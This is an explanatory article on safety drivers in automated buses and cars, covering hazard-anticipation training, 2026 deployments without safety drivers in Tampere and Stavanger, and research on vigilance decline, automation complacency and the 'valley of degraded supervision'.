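# Safety drivers in automated buses and cars: anticipating hazards, responding to them and staying attentive

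## What a safety driver does

A safety driver sits in an automated vehicle, watches the road and the driving system, and takes control when necessary. Companies and agencies also call this person a safety operator or test driver, and the robotaxi company Waymo uses the name autonomous specialist. The job exists because operators put automated buses, shuttles and cars on public roads well before they or the licensing authorities are willing to let the vehicles run without a safety driver.

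A safety driver has to anticipate hazards and be ready to take over from the automation. The Federal Transit Administration's *Interactive PowerPoint Training to Improve Safety Driver Awareness* (2023) gives an example from CTfastrak, a bus-only road of just under ten miles between New Britain and Hartford, Connecticut. The example comes from training scenarios that the Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, wrote for the safety drivers of three automated buses. A large concrete pillar beside the right-hand entry to a crosswalk hides anyone waiting there from both the driver and the bus's sensors, though the driver may notice a shadow or some movement near it. While the bus is still some way off, the driver should already be looking at the ground beside the pillar, expecting someone to step out, and ready to take control of the bus's speed. On these buses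 that means keeping a foot near the brake, because pressing the pedal also switches the automation off. The driver has to do this on every trip, although on most trips nobody steps out.

### The system under supervision

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, at least under set conditions. The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and the term ADS covers Levels 3 to 5. Most of the evidence on people who monitor automation on the road comes from Levels 2 and 4. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed while a human supervises constantly. A Level 4 system drives the vehicle within set conditions and is designed to bring it to a safe stop without human help when it cannot continue.

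The operational design domain (ODD) of an automated driving system is the set of roads, weather, light and other conditions for which engineers built it. Even a barrel lying in the lane may take a bus outside its ODD. The bus should then make a failsafe stop, in which it halts safely by itself and waits.

In principle, a Level 2 car needs its human at every moment and a Level 4 bus does not need one at all. In practice, both can have a person sitting behind a wheel that turns by itself. But the owner of a Level 2 car is making their own journey in a finished product, and probably nobody has trained them to supervise it. A paid safety driver works shifts, often over the same few miles, in a vehicle whose software may still be on trial. The employer can select, train, schedule and observe that driver. Findings about car owners therefore apply only partly to safety drivers, who do a similar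 job of watching but with different training, supervision and hours.

In *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications*, Becker, Nasser and Brewer (2020) applied ISO 26262, the car industry's voluntary standard on malfunctioning electronics, to Level 0 to Level 2 systems on a generic 40-foot bus. The standard includes a rating for how easily a driver can avert a given hazard. To illustrate how professional training might affect this rating, they suggested that 90 to 99 per cent of trained bus drivers might avert a hazard that fewer than 90 per cent of ordinary car drivers could. These percentages are bands in the rating scheme and were not measured on the road. They also concern drivers of partly automated buses, who have more to do than someone monitoring a Level 4 system.

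### Anticipation, mitigation and attention

The Volpe Center breaks the job into three skills. One is hazard anticipation, which means knowing where and when a latent hazard could appear, and looking there. A latent hazard is a threat that has not yet materialised but that a driver can predict from clues, such as a van parked just before a crosswalk. A threat that emerges without any clues does not count as latent, and no trainer can teach a driver to anticipate it.

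Some latent hazards are environmental: the driver cannot see the threat but can infer it from the surroundings. The pillar is one example, and the driver has to watch the place where the threat could appear. Another on the same busway is a long wall that blocks the view of a signalised intersection where cross traffic often runs the red light. Other latent hazards are behavioural, meaning that the threat is visible but the driver is unsure what it will do next. For example, when a person is standing on a station platform where passengers tend to run across the busway, the driver has to watch that person and judge whether they are drifting towards the road.

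Behavioural and environmental hazards can be hard to tell apart in poor light. The Volpe Center gives the example of a dark underpass on a sunny day. It classes people or animals on the shaded shoulder as behavioural hazards and objects on the roadway as environmental hazards, but the shadow may hide all of them equally well.

Hazard mitigation is choosing and preparing the action that would avert the hazard. The Volpe Center gave its trainees three options at each location: get ready to take over the steering, get ready to take over the speed, or keep monitoring. Preparing matters because a driver who braked at every empty crosswalk would end automated driving each time, and little of the service would be automated. Holding a foot over the brake leaves the automation on and lets the driver brake sooner if someone enters the crosswalk.

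Attention maintenance means keeping the eyes and mind on the road, with only short glances away and none near a latent hazard. The Volpe Center limits each glance away to two seconds. This skill depends on anticipation, because a driver who does not know where the hazards are cannot tell when a glance is safe. The two-second limit also covers only the eyes, so a driver can comply with it while thinking about something else.

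The Volpe Center explains why these skills belong together by matching them to the three stages of situation awareness in a model by Mica Endsley, an American human factors engineer. In that model, a person perceives what is around them, then understands it, then projects what will happen next. The Volpe Center pairs attention maintenance with perception, hazard anticipation with understanding, and hazard mitigation with projection, which it calls prediction.

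Pairing attention with perception works well enough, since a driver looking at a phone perceives very little of the road. The other two pairings are looser. Endsley's last stage is projection, an expectation about what the pedestrian or the truck will do in the coming seconds. Mitigation is the choice of a response, and in her model decisions and actions follow from situation awareness without being part of it. The Volpe Center links the two by referring to the prediction of required actions, which is different from predicting events. If anything, anticipation fits projection better, because expecting someone to appear from behind a pillar is a forecast. The distinction matters for testing because a good score on anticipation doesn't guarantee a good response. A driver may foresee the pedestrian and still grab the wheel when braking was the right choice.

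### Why a Level 4 bus still carries a safety driver

A Level 4 bus is designed to bring itself to a safe stop, but it still needs a safety driver. The level describes what the designers intend, and someone has to check whether the bus achieves it on the road. The Volpe Center prepared its Connecticut training before the buses arrived. It assumed that the automation would perform exactly as expected, but acknowledged that whether the bus would really have Level 4 capabilities was "still open to question". The safety driver is also needed because the bus makes a failsafe stop only when it detects trouble. If the sensors miss a pedestrian altogether, they won't trigger a stop, and the driver is the remaining protection.

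The law may also require a safety driver. When the transport authority Kolumbus ran small automated shuttles outside Stavanger, Norway, its licence required an employee on board who was ready to intervene, according to ITS International's *Kolumbus to operate autonomous bus service in Norway* (2018). In Connecticut, the state transport department promised that a driver would always be behind the wheel, according to AASHTO Journal's *Grants to Help Connecticut Test Automated Bus Technology*.

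A safety driver can prevent some unnecessary stops. If a barrel is lying in the lane, a driver who knows the bus's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to handle, can recognise that the bus is about to reach its limits, take over beforehand and steer round the barrel. If the bus has already stopped, the driver has to work out why before moving off. At an intersection where walls block the view, a sensor may have failed, or a car may be about to run the light. At an underpass, the sensors may have detected something in the shadow that the driver cannot see because their eyes are adjusted to bright sun.

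The Federal Transit Administration report treats all this as a matter of efficiency because it assumes a Level 4 bus would keep itself safe anyway. Even if that assumption is correct, taking over to save time can affect safety. A driver who sees an apparently clear underpass and overrides the stop removes the system's protection just when the system has information the driver lacks. A safety driver therefore needs to know both the road and what the sensors can detect.

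### What is particular to buses

Much of what applies to a safety driver in a car also applies in a bus. The largest difference is that bus passengers may be standing and usually wear no seat belts. Becker and colleagues point out that a car can brake harder than a bus because its designers assume the occupants are wearing belts. In a bus, hard braking that spares a pedestrian may throw passengers to the floor. A bus also needs a longer distance to stop. An article in the trade magazine Sustainable Bus, written from the industry's side, says that a bus travelling at up to 50 km/h cannot make a failsafe stop at once, and that an emergency stop would often be undesirable even if it could, because people are standing in the aisle.

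A safety driver needs to see hazards early enough to slow the bus gently. A driver who sees one late has to choose between braking hard, which can injure passengers, and endangering people outside the bus. Needless hard stops are also a risk to passengers, so the driver has to avoid false alarms as well.

Buses also stop, open their doors and pull away all day. Becker and colleagues identified 18 vehicle-level hazards, two of which do not exist for cars: the bus moves while a passenger door is open, or it stops too far from the kerb for passengers, particularly those with impaired mobility, to get on or off safely. They rated steering faults one grade more serious in buses than in cars. Buses operate around crowds and pedestrians more than cars do, which raised the ratings for how often people outside the bus would be at risk and how badly they might be hurt. Having a skilled driver at the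 wheel brought the overall ratings back to roughly those of a car. Becker and colleagues warn that this may not hold at Levels 4 and 5, where there may be no such driver.

A bus also has a timetable to keep. When it stops needlessly, it delays its passengers, as a private car would, but also everyone waiting further down the line and, on a single-lane busway, the buses behind. The safety driver therefore has a good reason to take over early, but could also be tempted to move off again before understanding why the bus stopped.

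On a fixed route, a pillar that can hide a pedestrian is in the same place every day, so an operator can survey the line, list latent hazards like this and teach drivers each one. A driver testing cars across a whole city has no such list. But a fixed route is also repetitive, and a driver who passes the same pillar for months without incident has less and less reason to expect anyone behind it.

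### Who still uses safety drivers in late 2026

Most automated buses still carry a safety driver. Demonstrations with safety drivers began around 2015, and Sustainable Bus observes that ten years later they were still most of what the industry had to show. That began to change in a few places in 2026.

Small automated buses on line 301 in Tampere, Finland, ran with a safety driver from November 2025 and without one from 24 June 2026. The city's announcement, *Driverless robot bus* (Tamminen, 2026), gave that date in advance, and Kaleva's *Robottibussit huristelevat nyt Tampereella ilman turvakuljettajia* (2026) reported that the change went ahead. Staff in a remote centre follow the buses in real time and can intervene. The buses run slowly on a set route and carry at most 12 passengers, who must all stay seated and belted, so no one is standing if the bus stops suddenly. The city also warns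 other road users to keep their distance because the bus may stop suddenly.

In Stavanger, an 8.3-metre electric bus with room for up to 52 people, the Karsan e-ATAK, has carried passengers in ordinary traffic since June 2022. The route was later extended to include signalised intersections and a tunnel of about 800 metres. For most of its time in service the bus had a safety driver, who did "little more than monitor the system", according to Computer Weekly. In April 2026 (IAA Transportation, *Unsupervised Autonomous Scheduled Bus*, 2026), the Norwegian Public Roads Administration allowed Kolumbus and the operator Vy to run the bus without a safety driver on selected sections of the line (Urban Transport Magazine, *Stavanger as a European real-world testbed*).

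However, a bus with permission to run without a driver may not yet be doing so. Karsan was aiming for a driverless start by the third quarter of 2026, and on 22 July Teknisk Ukeblad's *Norge får første selvkjørende buss i Europa* (2026) reported that the start was still to come, later that month. The headline called the bus Europe's first without a driver, although Tampere's had already been running for four weeks.

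*Norge blir först i Europa med förarlös buss* (Staunstrup, 2026) describes the Stavanger plan, in which a host on board helps passengers but does not drive, and operators in a control centre watch through cameras and must approve lane changes and overtaking.

Elsewhere the picture is mixed:

- In Tallinn, Hyundai cars that a Berlin start-up has fitted with a rooftop kit of sensors and computers already run without safety drivers, according to Kugoth (2026), in *Autonomes Fahren im ÖPNV*. On-demand pilots in two German states are at the planning stage.
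- In Cambridge, England, the bus trial still depended on a person at the wheel in the winter of 2025–26. The author of Bus and Train User's *Autonomous bus trials in Cambridge* (2026) had found the bus running in manual mode shortly before Christmas, and reported in March that the technology had settled down. A further two-year phase, planned to start in September 2026, was to look at commercial operation, according to Moving People's *Riding the Cambridge Connector or how do we commercialise autonomous buses*.
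- In Gothenburg, where a tram ran into the back of an e-ATAK with a safety driver on board in May 2026, the transport company Västtrafik has given up its city-centre pilot, as Teknisk Ukeblad's *Göteborg gir opp selvkjørende buss* reported.

Robotaxi companies are well ahead of bus operators in automated driving. Waymo carries paying passengers in US cities with nobody at the wheel, and Seattle Transit Blog (2026) judged the Chinese companies Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide to be slightly ahead of their American rivals. Robotaxi developers still use safety drivers for testing, for instance when they bring their cars to a new city.

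Where buses run without a safety driver, some of the monitoring has moved to a control room. Applied Autonomy, the company behind Stavanger's control software, wants one remote operator to oversee several buses at once, its chief executive, Olav Madland, says in Sustainable Bus' *Norwegian authority approves driverless Karsan e-Atak operation without safety driver*. Madland presents this as the way to make automated buses financially viable, but each bus would get only part of one person's attention.

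## Theory and laboratory studies of sustained attention

People who watch for rare events get worse at detecting them over time, and much of the decline comes within the first half hour. During the Second World War, Royal Air Force radar observers on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay missed more German submarines the longer they watched, even though they were thoroughly trained and had good reason to try hard. The RAF asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

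### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a pointer that moved round a dial in regular steps. Occasionally the pointer made a double step, which the watcher had to report. Each session lasted two hours. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a book on tank crews and similar teams, reports that accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and then declined more slowly until the end.

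Many laboratories have reproduced the vigilance decrement, the decline in people's detection of signals as they keep watch. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, redraws the curves from three laboratories where observers had to detect about 30 signals an hour. In one, detections fell from about 85 per cent to about 75. In the other two, they fell from around 70 per cent to slightly above 50, over 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other.

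Later work placed the decline earlier than Mackworth's two-hour sessions suggest. Teichner concluded in 1974 that it is usually complete 20 to 35 minutes into a watch, and that at least half of it happens in the first 15 minutes. Relieving a safety driver after two hours would therefore be too late to prevent most of it. At 30 miles an hour, a ten-mile busway takes 20 minutes, so much of the decline could happen before the end of the first run, though stops at stations would break up the watch.

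Mackworth also found that a telephone call in the middle of the session, a half-hour break or feedback on results could reduce or remove the decrement. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In 1958 Jenkins gave some watchers a 30-second interruption every five minutes and found that their performance declined much less than that of people who watched without a pause. Short, frequent interruptions look more promising for safety drivers than reminders to concentrate, although a moving bus offers few safe moments to interrupt the driver.

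Watchers also respond more slowly as a watch goes on. McCormack found in 1958 that response times lengthened over a watch of 40 to 50 minutes. A slow response still counts as a detection in the laboratory, but on the road it may come too late. If a driver takes an extra half second to react, a bus at 50 km/h travels about seven metres further.

The laboratory figures may not carry over directly to driving. Mackworth's double step lasted only a moment, whereas a barrel in the lane stays there until the driver sees it. Donald Broadbent, a British psychologist, reviewed the field in 1971 and concluded that detections do not decline when the signal stays in view. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people miss brief signals more often than long ones, and that the benefit of a longer signal levels off at about four seconds. The decrement should therefore matter most for hazards that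 leave little time, such as someone stepping out from behind a pillar.

People monitoring a display also shift their attention towards the parts where signals are most likely. On a fixed route, this may help safety drivers notice hazards at crosswalks they know to be dangerous but make them more likely to miss hazards elsewhere.

### Why attention declines

Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, describe two main theories of sustained attention, using people who monitor automated cars as their chief example. According to the overload theory, watching is hard work because holding attention in one place uses mental resources, and people perform worse once they have depleted them. According to the underload theory, people become bored and less alert because the task is too easy and monotonous and rarely requires a response.

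Some underload theorists see mind-wandering as a way for bored people to stay stimulated. Others give it a larger role, arguing that thoughts drift to personal matters by default and that the control keeping them on the task weakens as the watch goes on.

Each explanation leads to different expectations about a safety driver:

- If watching depletes resources, the driver should be at their worst after a long stretch of heavy traffic, and rest should restore them. Any extra duty, such as logging faults or answering passengers, would use up attention sooner.
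- If the trouble is underload, the quiet stretches should be the dangerous ones. A busy junction would help to keep the driver alert, and so might a modest extra task, such as naming hazards aloud.
- If the mind wanders, performance should be patchy, with normal minutes and blank ones. Neither a limit on glances away nor a camera that only tracks gaze would catch the problem.

The evidence does not settle which theory is right. A telephone call helped watchers even though it was nothing like a proper rest, which is hard to explain with a strict depletion theory. Chong and Baldwin describe an experiment by Massar and colleagues that raises a similar difficulty. People whose rewards depended on their performance did better and stayed engaged for longer, and it's hard to see why payment would restore a resource that had simply run out.

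Chong and Baldwin point out that nobody has settled what the "resources" are. The resources are unlikely to be the brain's fuel, because the brain's total energy use hardly changes between rest and a demanding task, and local differences in blood flow are 5 per cent or less. Chong and Baldwin suggest instead that strain builds up on the connections between neurons and that sleep later relieves it. They keep both theories, treating underload as a source of passive fatigue and overload as a source of active fatigue.

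Experiments on task difficulty have had mixed results. When Jerison had people monitor three displays at once, their performance began to decline with the first signals. But Adams and his associates gave people complex displays with 6 to 36 places where a signal could appear, and found little or no decline over several hours, although people missed many signals at a steady rate. Loeb and colleagues later found that extra mental demand helps only up to a rather low level, beyond which the decline returns.

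A road is more like Adams's displays than Mackworth's clock, which is mildly encouraging. There is probably no single cause. Klein and Feltmate conclude that each theory is partly right and that several causes often operate together. An operator planning shifts has to allow for a driver who is overworked in the city centre and bored on the busway twenty minutes later.

Practice may prevent the vigilance decrement. Fisk and Schneider trained people over several hundred trials until they detected the signal automatically, and found that their performance then held steady throughout the session. The decrement appeared only in tasks that still took deliberate effort. A safety driver who has learned to look at the foot of a certain pillar without thinking may keep doing so when tired, but this kind of practice works for hazards that look much the same each time.

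### Sensitivity and caution

A watcher may miss a signal because they cannot tell it from the background, or because they half notice it and decide it is probably nothing. Psychologists separate these two causes using signal detection theory, which they adopted from research on perception.

The theory assumes that at every moment the watcher has some amount of evidence that something is wrong. When nothing is wrong, the amount varies around a low average. When there is a real signal, it varies around a higher one. The watcher responds whenever the evidence passes a cut-off, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. In the simplest version, both sets of evidence follow bell curves of the same width, and

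d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For instance, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.05) is −1.64.

For a safety driver, a hit is a necessary takeover and a false alarm is an unnecessary one. Suppose a driver starts a shift with a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. The invented figures below show two ways the hit rate could fall to 60 per cent.

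| | Hits | False alarms | Criterion (standard deviations above the "nothing wrong" average) | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the shift | 80% | 5% | 1.64 | 2.5 |
| Later, if the driver is more cautious | 60% | 1% | 2.33 | 2.6 |
| Later, if the driver is less sensitive | 60% | 5% | 1.64 | 1.9 |

In both later cases the driver misses 40 per cent of the real problems, twice as many as before. If false alarms have dropped to 1 per cent, the driver can still tell a problem from normal running about as well as at the start but now waits for stronger evidence before acting, whereas a driver whose false alarms have stayed at 5 per cent has become less able to tell the two apart.

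An employer who counts only missed hazards cannot tell whether a driver has become less sensitive to hazards or too reluctant to take over, and the two problems need different remedies. Rest, better visibility or a clearer display might restore sensitivity. A reluctant driver needs a reason to act on weaker evidence, but a company that reprimands drivers for needless takeovers gives them a reason to wait. Bus drivers have a further reason to wait because a takeover can endanger standing passengers.

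Psychologists have argued since 1963 about whether the vigilance decrement comes from growing caution about reporting a signal or from a loss of sensitivity to it. In 1977 John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, concluded that growing caution almost always accounts for part of the decrement and often for all of it. Two years later Raja Parasuraman reported that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and the watcher had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. But in 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of them.

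Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that many of these losses of sensitivity could be artefacts. In most modern experiments, people raise hardly any false alarms even at the start, so the false-alarm rate has almost no room to fall. When people become more cautious, only their hits decrease, and their calculated sensitivity drops even if their true sensitivity has not changed. Klein and Feltmate accept that this can happen but think it does not justify dismissing sensitivity loss altogether.

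Lapses of attention look like a mixture of caution and lost sensitivity in averaged results, because someone whose mind wanders for a minute makes no responses, right or wrong. In 2021 McCarley and Yamani separated the three by varying the strength of the signals, and found evidence for all of them. Another group applied the method to a larger dataset and again found evidence for lapses, but not for lost sensitivity.

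By Parasuraman's reasoning, a safety driver's sensitivity might decline more for some hazards than for others. To notice that the bus has not begun to slow for a stop, the driver has to compare its speed with a memory of its usual speed there, whereas noticing a person lying in the lane requires no such comparison.

People grow more cautious about responding for a fairly sensible reason. They start a session expecting more signals than they will get, then learn how rare the signals are and respond less often to match. Craig found strong support for this explanation in a reanalysis of 30 published studies. A safety driver who meets one real failure a month also learns to expect few failures. Training with frequent signals may counter this effect. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people who first train this way detect more signals later, even when signals have become rare. This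 favours training drivers with many staged failures before they go out on a bus that seldom fails.

### Complacency and the ironies of automation

Mackworth's participants watched a bare dial, whereas a safety driver watches a machine that is itself dealing with the hazards. The driver can come to depend on the machine and so monitor less, which researchers call automation complacency.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave the first experimental evidence that complacency caused by automation affects performance. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a desktop computer. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunction that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants,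 at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than people whose automation varied in reliability. Automation that always behaves the same way gives its supervisor little reason to keep checking, so high reliability alone does not explain the harm.

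The effect disappeared when participants had nothing to do but monitor, and they then caught the misses very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. Complacency in this experiment was partly a matter of priorities, since people with three tasks neglected the one that seemed not to need their attention. This is a reason to give safety drivers no other duties, and not to relieve their boredom with extra tasks unless those tasks direct their attention to the road. But each session lasted only half an hour, and a safety driver with no other task may find one, such as using a phone.

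Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, tried to separate the effect of being rarely needed from the effect of working for a long time. Twelve volunteers monitored a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes and judged whether each of its changes to speed, altitude, heading or flaps followed a rule. The wait between changes ranged from 8 to 92 seconds. Short waits were the most common, in proportions chosen so that the volunteers could not use the time since the last change to predict the next one.

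People responded more slowly after longer waits. They also looked around the display less, both after long waits and late in the session, but other measures, including blinks and how far the eyelids were open, differed between the two conditions. A camera might in principle distinguish a driver who has disengaged from one who is losing alertness. A working device is still some way off, because the study tested only twelve people, aged 24 to 31, and its predictions of slow responses were only better than chance. The longest wait was also about a minute and a half, whereas a safety driver may wait for days.

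The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the wider problem in "Ironies of automation" (1983), ten years before the complacency experiment. She argued that engineers automate a job because they regard people as unreliable, but leave people the parts they can't work out how to automate. They also ask people to monitor the machine, which people do badly. Meanwhile, the operator's skills fade from lack of use. When the automation fails, an operator who is out of practice has to deal with a situation that is probably unusual, because the automation would otherwise have coped with it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training people.

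She was thinking mainly of industrial plants, where an operator may have minutes to work out what has gone wrong. A safety driver has only seconds and, if the bus drives itself well, gets little practice at driving it. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of research on how much automated systems should show their users, describes much the same problem as the "automation conundrum", in which supervisors become less likely to notice critical information and step in effectively as automation becomes more reliable.

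### How much the machine does

Automation can improve by becoming more reliable or by taking over more of the work. Researchers divide a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation is higher when a machine covers more of these stages or does more within each. A collision warning covers only the first two, while a Level 4 bus covers all four.

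*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* explains that people who take over a task when automation fails can be slower or less accurate than if they had been doing it by hand all along. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 experiments to test whether this gets worse as the degree of automation rises. They called the expected pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

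Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so Onnasch and colleagues worked with rankings. Within each experiment they ranked the versions of the automation from least to most automated, ranked people's results in the same way, and calculated how well the two orders agreed. Their measure, Kendall's tau, runs from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for identical ones.

| Outcome as the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average tau |
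|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails and people take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

On average, more automation went with better routine performance, a lighter workload and worse recovery after a failure, but results varied considerably between experiments. Five of the nine experiments on recovery found the expected harm, and the other four did not. Two of the eleven on situation awareness found that more automation improved it.

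The largest harm appeared when automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. In the experiments that compared these two kinds of system, tau for recovery was −0.90, but only two of them seem to have measured recovery, so the figure is much less reliable than it looks. If the pattern is real, it affects every safety driver, because an automated driving system chooses all the actions. Onnasch and colleagues advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery matters. The Volpe Center's exercise, in which drivers choose a response to each hazard, restores some of that involvement. It is unclear whether a choice that the driver makes silently and seldom carries out gives the same protection.

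Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and critics have asked whether the results hold for professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear power crews in a full-scale control-room simulator. At higher degrees of automation, the crews handled failures no worse and had better situation awareness. In an earlier exchange with another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple tasks are a poor guide to them.

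Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment had not properly tested the lumberjack effect, because a valve in the plant had failed while the automation, which helped crews to follow procedures, kept working. They also objected that the researchers had measured situation awareness by asking crews which readings were important instead of what the readings were. With eight crews in each condition, a real effect could have gone unnoticed. Operators also reported feeling more out of touch at higher degrees of automation.

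The point about the valve matters most for safety drivers, because the nuclear experiment has little bearing on failures of the automation itself, such as software overlooking a pedestrian. The failed valve is more like a burst tyre on an automated bus, where the automation may still help. But Jamieson and Skraaning are right that studies of students doing desktop tasks are a weak basis for predicting what trained people will do in a setting they know well. Wickens and colleagues themselves say the question is open for real workplaces.

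In a more recent experiment simulating air traffic, some participants supervised more advanced automation with the help of software that highlighted aircraft on a possible collision course. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) concludes that having both could help when only the advanced automation fails, but could do harm when the highlighting fails too, because people had relied on it to know where to look. Some automated vehicles have a screen that shows the safety driver what the sensors have detected. If the sensors miss a pedestrian, the screen won't show the pedestrian either, and a driver who watches the screen closely may be worse off than one who looks through the windscreen.

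### When better automation makes testing more dangerous

If people supervise worse as failures become rarer, an improvement in the automation could make a test vehicle more dangerous for a time. Koopman and Osyk (2019) apply this idea to road testing in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They treat the vehicle and its safety driver as one system and set three conditions for calling it safe: the driver must be alert and able to respond in time, the driver must handle the failure adequately, and the failures must be of a kind and frequency that a person can realistically supervise.

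The last condition is the unusual one. A developer would normally take fewer failures to be better in every way. Koopman and Osyk describe five regions, running from frequent failures to almost none:

1. The automation fails dangerously every few seconds. The driver should stop the test, and the vehicle should not be on a public road at all.
2. It fails fairly often but works, or does no harm, most of the time. The driver stays attentive because the next failure is probably minutes away at most. The main risks are a poor response and eventual fatigue.
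3. It fails infrequently. The driver loses focus, yet failures are still common enough to be a serious danger.
4. It fails very infrequently, and it detects most of its own failures early enough to warn the driver. Even a fairly disengaged driver may then cope.
5. It essentially never fails. The driver is there in case that belief turns out to be wrong.

Koopman and Osyk call the third region the "valley of degraded supervision". The reason for it is a simple product. If the automation fails *f* times per mile, and the driver responds too late or wrongly in a share *m* of cases, the rate of unhandled failures is *f* × *m*. Some invented figures show what can happen:

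| Automation failures | Share the driver does not handle | Unhandled failures |
|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 miles | 1% | One per 100,000 miles |
| One per 10,000 miles | 20% | One per 50,000 miles |
| One per 10,000 miles | 10% | One per 100,000 miles |
| One per 100,000 miles | 100% | One per 100,000 miles |

In the second row, the automation fails a tenth as often as in the first, but the driver misses twenty times as large a share of the failures, so unhandled failures are twice as frequent. If the driver missed 10 per cent in the second row, unhandled failures would be equally frequent in both. In general, when failures become rarer by some factor, the combined system gets safer only if the share that the driver misses grows by less than that factor.

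The valley has to end because a driver cannot miss more than all of the failures. In the last row, the automation fails only once per 100,000 miles, so the vehicle is no worse than in the first row even if the driver is asleep, and any further improvement in the automation is a net gain.

The product leaves out the harm from needless hard braking. It also gives all failures equal weight, although some are more dangerous or harder to spot than others. A bus that drifts slowly towards the kerb gives its driver more signs that something is wrong than one that fails to slow for a pedestrian.

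Koopman and Osyk drew their curves from hypothetical figures, so the curves show that a valley is possible, but not how deep it is or at what failure rate a real vehicle would enter it. To find out, a company would have to know how often failures occur and how often its drivers miss them, and misses are hard to count because many do no visible harm. The laboratory work makes some decline in supervision likely, but it does not establish that the share of failures a driver misses would grow faster than the failure rate falls, as a valley requires.

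Koopman and Osyk recommend that, as automation goes from immature to moderately mature, companies check drivers' alertness more strictly and keep up their training, and ease off only when the vehicle by itself approaches the safety of an ordinary human driver. Managers may be tempted to relax supervision sooner if months go by without trouble.

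## Simulator and test-track experiments

In a driving simulator or on a closed track, researchers stage the hazards, so they can count how many a driver misses, which is hard to do on a public road. Most of these experiments tested ordinary drivers, often students, in Level 2 or Level 3 cars. A Level 3 car drives itself within set conditions and signals the driver to take over when it nears its limits. Until then the driver may look away, which a safety driver is not allowed to do.

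### Missed hazards on a long drive

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested whether the vigilance decrement appears when people monitor an automated car. For 40 minutes, 22 young adults sat in a simulated car that steered itself and controlled its own speed. Other cars stood at intersections along the road, some at a safe distance and some dangerously close, and the automation could not detect which were too close. The participants had to press a button on the steering wheel whenever they saw a car that was dangerously close.

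Participants monitoring an automated vehicle detected 30 per cent fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, and reacted more slowly, according to *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. They also found the monitoring difficult and stressful, although they only had to watch and press a button.

The same team then repeated the experiment with 60 licensed drivers, mostly students, and varied how hard the monitoring task was. The simulated car travelled at 60 miles an hour along a straight road in fog. It passed a stopped car every two seconds for half of the participants and every four seconds for the rest. About one in 19 stopped cars was dangerous, meaning its front end stuck out 38 centimetres into the lane. Each car stayed in view for a third of a second. The stopped cars alternated between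 left and right for some participants and appeared on a random side for others.

Rice University's *Warning* (2019) reports that accuracy fell by 7 to 21 per cent over the 40 minutes. Even in the first ten minutes, the success rate was at best about 88 per cent. The only reliable drop came between the first ten minutes and the second ten, which agrees with the older laboratory finding that much of the decline happens within 15 minutes.

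Participants did worse when cars came more often and when they could not predict the side. The researchers took this as evidence that monitoring overloads people. But the overload theory also predicts a steeper decline under heavier demands, and the groups' declines did not differ by a statistically reliable amount. Even the easier version showed people 15 cars a minute, so the experiment did not include the empty stretches where boredom would be the more likely problem.

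The participants became less able to tell dangerous cars from safe ones and more reluctant to press the button. Some of the reluctance may come from the practice drive, in which dangerous cars were about twice as common. Their reduced ability to tell the cars apart is harder to explain this way. Participants' performance differed between the easy and hard versions, but their ratings of workload did not. If safety drivers are no better at judging their own workload, asking them how they are coping will not show when a route has become too demanding.

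Long drives also tire people who steer for themselves, so a decline under automation does not by itself show that automation caused it. Greenlee and colleagues later gave the same 40-minute task to people driving manually and to people monitoring automation. *Mind the road* (Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues, 2025) reports that correct detections fell in both groups, but only the people monitoring automation became worse at telling hazards from harmless cars. They also raised more false alarms as the task went on.

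The decline is smaller when hazards are easier to see. Mishler and Chen, in *Boring but Demanding*, showed 117 people, with an average age of 20, a 45-minute video of a drive in a partially automated car. An oncoming car passed about every two seconds. Of these 1,350 cars, 68 crossed the centre line, and participants had five seconds to press a key each time. They caught 98.7 per cent of the first quarter of these hazards and 93.8 per cent of the last quarter. Their average response slowed from 1.03 to 1.11 seconds, or about one extra metre of travel at 50 km/h.

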